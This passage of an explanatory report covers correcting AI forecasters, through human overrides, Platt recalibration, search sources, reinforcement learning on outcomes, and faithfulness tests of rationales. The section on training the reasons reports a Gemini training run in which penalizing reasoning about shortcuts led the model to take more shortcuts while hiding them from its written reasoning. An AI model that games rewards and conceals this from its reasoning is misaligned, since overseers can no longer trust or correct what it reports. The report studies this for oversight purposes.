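| Supplier goes bankrupt | 7% | 9% | 40% | Yes | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Regulator approves product | 80% | 78% | 50% | Yes | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Port workers strike | 15% | 16% | 45% | No | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Rival cuts prices | 30% | 32% | 60% | No | 0.10 | 0.36 |

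The overrides averaged 0.29, worse than the 0.25 of the forecasts they replaced. But everyone in the company will remember the bankruptcy, and without a log, that one success could easily persuade them to keep overriding.

Four overrides are too few to show whether overriding helps. Suppose overrides move forecasts by 30 points, from 20% to 50%, and the true chance is 50%. Showing reliably that they help would take about 87 independent overrides. If they move forecasts by only 10 points, from 40% to 50%, it would take 784. A company that makes twenty overrides a year could therefore learn within five years whether its large ones are worthwhile, but would need about 39 years for the small ones. This is a good reason to ban small overrides unless they would change an action. If the large ones are useful but too strong, the company can treat them as another forecast and fit a weight to them.

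### What people do with AI forecasts

The newest evidence on overriding is discouraging. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one.

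The ratio makes people's judgment look worse than it was. Since three quarters of the advice was correct, random overrides would have added three errors for each one they fixed. People overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could partly tell them apart. But they were still right only 64% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

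None of this tests Meehl's rule, because the participants had no private facts about the cars. It is evidence against overriding on general impressions.

People also need to see outcomes to learn which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions on science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the good adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the good adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw mistakes.

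Someone using forecasts for 2040 is in the same position as the people without feedback, so growing more comfortable with the system is no evidence that it deserves more weight. A company can give staff some feedback by having them follow the forecaster's short-term questions and showing them the outcomes, though accuracy on those questions may not carry over to long-term forecasts.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, September 2026) measured how far people move toward advice. In the experiment, 69 participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw a recommendation, and forecast again. The fitted weight on the recommendation was 0.65 when it was described as coming from an organization's AI system, and 0.55 when it was attributed to a personal AI assistant or a human expert. But the uncertainty was large, and the tasks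 differed between sources. A second measure, the average of how far each person moved, reversed the order, with 0.38 for the organization's AI, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. The experiment therefore doesn't show which source people trust most, though it does show that they typically kept a substantial share of their own first guess.

When both AI recommendations appeared together, people gave them a combined weight of 0.65 and their own judgment a weight of 0.35. That could be a mistake if the two systems run on the same model, because the second recommendation may add little information.

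Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people forecasting with and without AI on 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The people without AI had a Brier score of 0.147, and the AI models alone averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Brier score |
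|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little thought | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who checked their own guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which is worrying because many organizations expect staff to use AI this way. But the groups are tiny, Ming sorted people into them afterward, and people worked in teams of three that shared questions. The average for all 42 people with AI is safer to use because it doesn't depend on the sorting. It was about 0.136, slightly better than for people without AI and much worse than for the models alone.

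An earlier trial looks more favorable because it used a different comparison. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave some forecasters an assistant designed to reason like a superforecaster and others one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with a control group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the trial doesn't show why even the overconfident assistant helped. The trial also doesn't show that people should adjust an AI forecast. People can forecast better with an AI's help and still make the AI's own forecasts worse by adjusting them, and Ming's averages fit that pattern.

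Older research found both too little trust in algorithms and a preference for them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. The two findings are compatible, since people may start out trusting an algorithm and then lose too much trust in it when it makes errors.

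Good probability forecasts often look wrong. Someone who follows twenty independent forecasts of 7% has a 77% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen, even if every forecast is perfectly calibrated. An organization should therefore decide in advance how poor a record would lead it to give the forecaster less weight, rather than react to one memorable miss. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. So it may be worth letting staff make small, capped adjustments if they would otherwise ignore the system, even though nobody will be able to show that the adjustments improve accuracy.

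The best evidence from ordinary business is a 2009 study in which Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies, where planners adjusted the output of statistical software. Downward adjustments improved accuracy much more often than upward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. Large adjustments also tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often damaged it, probably because planners made large adjustments when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit. The software couldn't read about the promotion, but an AI forecaster often can, so planners may now need to make fewer large adjustments.

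### Whether explanations help people spot bad advice

Mishra and colleagues gave half of their participants short explanations of the AI's advice. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made people's decisions slightly more accurate overall, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. People mostly just followed the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right 75% of the time. If the AI had usually been wrong, following it more often would have made them less accurate.

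Showing signs of agreement was more harmful. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. By design, the advice was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. But when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they overrode wrong advice only 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see the verdicts. Seeing them disagree had no effect. Both verdicts came from the same model, much like the runs that an AI forecaster averages. Telling users that all ten runs agreed could therefore persuade them more than it should.

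Other experiments have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Interventions meant to help people do this, including explanations, improved their performance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so experts might do better.

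Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they described how the AI had reached its answer and added no new evidence about the car. A forecaster's rationale can add evidence if it cites a document that the user can open and compare with the claim, but users may not do this. A company can test this by hiding the rationale for a random half of its forecasts and comparing the override logs. If overrides improve the Brier score more when staff can see the rationale, it is helping them find errors. If the only difference is that they override less often, the rationale may just be making them trust the forecasts more.

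## Correcting the forecaster

An override changes only one forecast, so if the same kind of error keeps appearing in the log, it is better to correct the forecaster. The table lists five corrections, from the easiest to the most extensive. An overseer should usually start at the top, because an easy correction can remove much of the error.

| Correction | Evidence that calls for it | Who can make it |
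|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the probabilities | Over hundreds of questions, events given 90% happen much more or less often than that | Anyone with the record |
| Improve the sources or combine more runs | Forecasts miss important articles, follow bad ones, or vary widely between runs | The vendor, and to some extent the user |
| Retrain on outcomes | The forecaster gives similar probabilities to events that happen and events that don't | The developer |
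| Train the reasons | Ablations change the forecast but not the rationale | The developer |
| Compute the number from recorded beliefs | Users must be able to trace the number or dispute it | The developer |

### Recalibration

Platt scaling replaces each stated probability *p* with a corrected one, *p*′:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *b* is below 1, the correction pulls forecasts toward 50%, and if *b* is above 1, it pushes them away. The constant *a* moves them all up or down. The Bridgewater system's version sets *a* to 0 and *b* to √3.

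The small forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied needs a correction in the other direction. Its answers given at 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given at 75% were right 44% of the time. In log-odds, 2.59 should become 0.85 and 1.10 should become −0.24. The line through those two points has slope *b* ≈ 0.73 and intercept *a* ≈ −1.04, which corrects a stated 85% to about 56%.

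A line fitted to two points is only an illustration. This one would turn 40% into 21%, although the model's forecasts below 50% were already nearly calibrated. A real fit uses all the resolved forecasts, picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most probable, and tests them on other questions. It also needs a lot of data. If about two thirds of the forecasts lie between 18 and 82%, the standard error of *b* is roughly 0.2 with 100 independent forecasts and 0.1 with 400. With only 100, a fitted value of 0.73 could come from a true value of 1, which means no stretching or shrinking.

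When Metaculus fitted Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, their average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. That is a good improvement for a step that takes almost no effort, but other systems gain less. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found no clear overall gain for a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Platt scaling made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse in the consistency experiments described earlier.

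A correction fitted to one type of question can do harm on another. The calibration error of Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster was 0.093 on the main test questions and 0.089 on sports questions, but 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. If a user applies the correction above where the forecaster is already well calibrated, turning a correct 85% into 56% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.08, five times the improvement the Metaculus bots gained. Bridgewater's correction would turn the 7% forecast that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040 into 1.1%. There are no resolved fourteen-year forecasts to fit a correction to, so there is no good reason to prefer the 1.1%.

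Recalibration also can't help a forecaster tell likely events from unlikely ones, because with a positive *b* it leaves forecasts in the same order. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer to Al Jazeera questions, the forecaster was more confident in the right answer only 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It needs better evidence or better judgment to improve on that.

### Better sources and more runs

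Search has the largest measured effect of any input. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gave several models the five most relevant passages from a news archive that stopped a month before each question resolved. Their accuracy rose by 9 to 18%, and adding more passages helped little. In a live test of the Bridgewater system, removing search multiplied the Brier score by 3.6.

Which search service to buy is less clear. Metaculus compared several over three seasons, and none gave bots a consistent advantage. In its survey of 39 bot makers, those who used more services tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. Some of that correlation may reflect how much effort the makers put in.

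The planted articles described earlier show how much harm one bad source can do. A vendor can have a second model screen the search results, as Murphy did to catch articles that revealed outcomes. An audit still flagged 1.5% of the results that passed. A screen for unreliable sources may also remove true but surprising reports. The vendor can test the screen by mixing planted articles with real ones and counting how many of each it removes. When a user finds a bad source, the vendor should rerun the other open questions that relied on it.

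Combining more runs removes random variation. If runs on the same question have a standard deviation of *s*, averaging *K* independent runs improves the expected Brier score over a single run by

*s*² × (1 − 1/*K*).

Averaging ten runs improved the Bridgewater system's score by 0.0042, which implies that *s* was about 7 percentage points. Averaging a thousand would improve it by only another 0.0005. An overseer can therefore measure *s* on a few dozen questions before paying for more runs.

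Running a model more times doesn't correct an error that most of the runs share. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took the median of seven forecasts from the open model Qwen3-32B. Taking the median improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.239 on Metaculus questions, but worsened it from 0.243 to 0.248 on a second set, which a language model had written from news articles. The calibration error rose on both sets.

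Averaging can also dilute the one run that got the answer right. Murphy's system made five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and their mean was 57%. One run gave 28% because its reasoning included the fact that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear, so that run scored 0.08 and the mean scored 0.32. A supervisor like Bridgewater's might catch such a case, but when Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests, it did worse overall than the plain mean.

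### Retraining on outcomes

If the forecaster still judges evidence badly when it has good sources, the developer can change the model. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 resolved questions:

1. The model receives a question and only the information published before a cutoff date.
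2. It makes four runs. Each writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.
3. A separate model, which can read later news, determines the outcome.
4. Each run earns a proper score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.
5. The developer subtracts the average reward of the four runs. Training then makes every word of the above-average runs more likely, and every word of the others less likely.

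Suppose four runs give 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and the true chance is 70%. These are their rewards after subtracting the average:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

When an event happens, training most strongly reinforces the run that was overconfident it would. An honest forecast scores best only on average, so the method needs thousands of questions.

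The correction lowered this model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 Metaculus questions from after the training period. On 500 questions written by a language model, it lowered the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198.

The original model forecast poorly, though, since its Brier score of 0.247 is barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Recalibrating its forecasts may also have achieved much of the improvement without retraining. If forecasts miss the observed frequencies by 0.218 on average, closing those gaps lowers the Brier score by at least 0.218², or 0.047. Allowing for chance in a sample of 293, the reduction is about 0.04, more than half of the total gain of 0.068. Turtel and colleagues compared the trained model with repeated runs and with a larger model, but not with a recalibrated version of the original. An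 overseer should ask a vendor for that comparison before paying for retraining.

The choice of reward also matters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained small models to answer about 52,000 questions without fixed options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and to state their confidence in each answer. Rewarding accuracy alone made the stated confidence worse than useless. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

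The second result arises because, under that score, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly stated at 10%, averages only 0.01, while "Unknown" at 0% scores 0. Adding a point for a correct answer raises the guess's average to 0.11 and still rewards honest confidence. With both rewards, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The finished 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS 120B on 302 held-out questions, although it trailed a few larger models on Metaculus questions.

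Leakage can ruin this kind of training. Before the researchers cleaned their data, more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers. A model trained on uncleaned questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints that real questions don't contain.

Retraining the forecaster on outcomes doesn't check its reasons, because the reward depends only on the probability it gives, while training reinforces every word of the run. If a run reaches 90% through a bad argument and the event happens, training makes the bad argument more likely too. Such arguments should become less common over many questions, but a sentence that has no effect on the probability can persist whether it is true or false.

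The forecaster with the overconfident 93% had been trained to forecast with reinforcement learning, and it still often changed its forecast without changing its reasoning. So a retrained model may still need recalibration, and it certainly needs a new round of ablations. Retraining is even less reassuring for the colds question. Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within days or weeks, so the rewards did not test judgment about 2040.

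### Training the reasons

A developer might try to fix bad reasons by rewarding good ones, or by penalizing reasoning that looks bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google did the second by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

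Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to about 46.

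This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run, once the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training can also teach.

The same incentive exists in forecasting, although the model was not a forecaster. Suppose a vendor is embarrassed that its forecaster relies on market prices, and penalizes any reasoning that mentions them. The forecaster can avoid the penalty by ignoring prices, which makes its forecasts worse, or by using them without saying so. In both cases, the analysis would look independent to a reader.

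Rewarding rationales that look good has the same flaw. If a developer trains on the quality score from the human forecasting tournament, the forecaster can learn to choose a number first and then add the markers that the score rewards. The score would then lose whatever value it had as a sign of accuracy. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and forecasting companies would do well to follow the same rule.

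Rewarding faithfulness may still be worthwhile if the reward depends on what moves the forecast and not on how the text looks. The prediction test described earlier could provide such a reward. A separate model reads the rationale and predicts how removing an article will change the forecast, and the rationale earns a reward if the forecast changes as predicted when the article is removed.

Two runs that both forecast 7% would then earn different rewards if only one rationale identified the article that kept the forecast low. Adding a base rate that didn't affect the forecast would not increase the reward. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations already help others predict the models' behavior, so such training would have something to build on.

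The main objection to the faithfulness reward is that a forecaster can become easier to predict by getting worse. If it answers 50% to every question, its answer never changes under an ablation, so any reader can predict it perfectly. The developer should therefore reward the forecast only for accuracy, and use the faithfulness reward only to train the rationale that the user reads, not the chain of thought. This separation is imperfect because the same model writes the rationale and the chain of thought, and habits learned in one may spread to the other.

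The rationale might also come to contain cues that the reading model understands and people don't. Changing the reading model often, and having people make some of the predictions, would make it harder for such cues to develop. Compute is a smaller obstacle. Turtel and colleagues' 5,120 questions require 20,480 runs for one pass through the data, and adding one ablation per question, with four runs each, would double that.

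The case for training AI forecasters this way still rests much more on argument than on evidence. A vendor that claims to have trained its forecaster this way should show results on a kind of test that the training didn't use, such as planted articles if it trained on ablations.

### Computing the number from recorded beliefs

A developer can instead design the forecaster to use its stated reasons in reaching its forecast. Murphy's system partly does this. After each search, the model updates a record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. It reads this record before choosing its next step, and it can take up to ten steps.

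In the WorldAtlas example, the record of the most accurate run shows more than a final rationale would. The forecast fell to 5% after the first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found the executive order behind the new name, stayed there for seven steps, and dropped to 28% at the end. An overseer can see when each change happened and what the model wrote at the time. But the model made the last change without a new search result, by combining two facts it already had, and the overseer can't tell from the record why that should lower the forecast by 37 points instead of 20.

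Keeping the record did not reduce accuracy overall. On 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and Cassi scored 70.8. Cassi made its forecasts live, while Murphy's came from a backtest with some leakage, so the lead is less certain than it looks.

The comparison with and without the record is fairer, because both versions were backtests. Adding the record improved the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. It worsened the score by 0.4 with GPT-5.4, which is small enough to be chance. On market questions, it also made the two Gemini models' runs agree more closely, and the standard deviation fell from about 10 points to 3.

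But in this design the model still writes the probability itself. For a number that follows from the reasons, a formula has to compute it. *LEAP*, the system mentioned at the start, works this way, and Murphy tested a version based on Bayes' rule. For each batch of search results, a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it weren't. Call the ratings *r*₁ and *r*₀. The formula is

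logit(final) = logit(start) + *α* × the sum of ln[(*r*₁ + 0.5)/(*r*₀ + 0.5)].

The factor *α* is below 1 because pieces of evidence overlap. If five articles repeat one news agency story, counting each in full would count the story five times.

Here is an invented calculation for the colds question, with a starting probability of 10% and *α* = 0.35:

| Evidence | Rating if infections halve | Rating if they don't | Change in log-odds |
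|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty years of failed vaccine work | 3 | 9 | −0.35 |
| A new, well-funded project | 8 | 4 | +0.22 |

The log-odds go from −2.20 to −2.32, so the forecast is 8.9%. A donor who thinks the vaccine history is irrelevant to nasal sprays can delete the first row and get 12.2%. Anyone can see how much that row counted in the formula without running an ablation. The ratings are still a model's unexplained judgments, but a skeptic can change a 3 to a 5 and see how the forecast changes.

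This kind of legibility reduced accuracy in Murphy's test. On 80 questions with the same search results, the best version of the formula scored 65.7, and the model that wrote its own probability scored 70.4. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1, so the formula achieved about a third of the model's gain from the evidence. The formula's Brier score was worse by 0.03, nearly twice the improvement that recalibration gave the Metaculus bots. The comparison also favored the formula, because Murphy chose the best *α* on the same questions.

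Eighty questions are too few to measure the loss precisely, and the ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, so a stronger model might reduce it. But some loss is to be expected, because a model that reads everything together can identify when two weak facts are strong in combination, as happened with WorldAtlas. A formula that adds up separate ratings can do this only if the rating model identifies the connection first.

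For questions with quick feedback, most users should keep the more accurate number. The formula is more attractive for questions like the one about 2040, where no record shows that the model's own number is better and a donor may need to argue with each assumption. Users can also run both. If the model forecasts 7% and the formula gives 8.9%, the listed evidence roughly accounts for the forecast. If the formula gives 30%, either the ratings are wrong or something outside the list is lowering the forecast, and users can look for it with an ablation.

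### Retesting after every change

After any of these corrections, the overseer should rerun the accuracy and faithfulness tests on questions that were not used to make the change.

Metaculus optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding forecasts that came close to the human crowd's. The new prompt beat the old one on that measure, but in a live tournament with about 350 questions, it earned an average of 2.76 points per question, while the old prompt earned 4.71.

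The old and new versions should answer the same questions at the same time. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and using the same questions removes most of that variation. With the standard deviation assumed in earlier examples, confirming a gain of 0.016 takes about 306 independent questions.

To check faithfulness, the overseer repeats the ablations on each version and compares the share of large forecast changes that the reasons don't reflect. With about 41 large changes per version, the overseer could reliably detect an increase as big as the one in Google's run, from 11.2% to 36.4%. About a third of ablations in Sarfati and colleagues' study moved the forecast by more than 5 points, so at that rate 41 large changes would require roughly 120 ablations. Detecting a rise from 23% to 33% would take about 312 large changes, or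 nearly 900 ablations, per version.

Recalibration needs a smaller retest because it doesn't change the model or its reasoning. It does change the forecast, so a rationale that supports 85% may accompany a forecast of 56%. The vendor should show both numbers and the correction applied. It should also repeat the consistency checks, since forecasts that added up to 100% may no longer do so after Platt scaling.

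Sometimes a new version of the forecaster will be more accurate but give less faithful explanations. A manufacturer that uses hundreds of one-year bankruptcy forecasts, and checks them against outcomes, can reasonably switch to it. A donor relying on a forecast for 2040 has only the explanations and the tests of them to go by, and should stay with the old version until the developer finds out why the explanations became less faithful.
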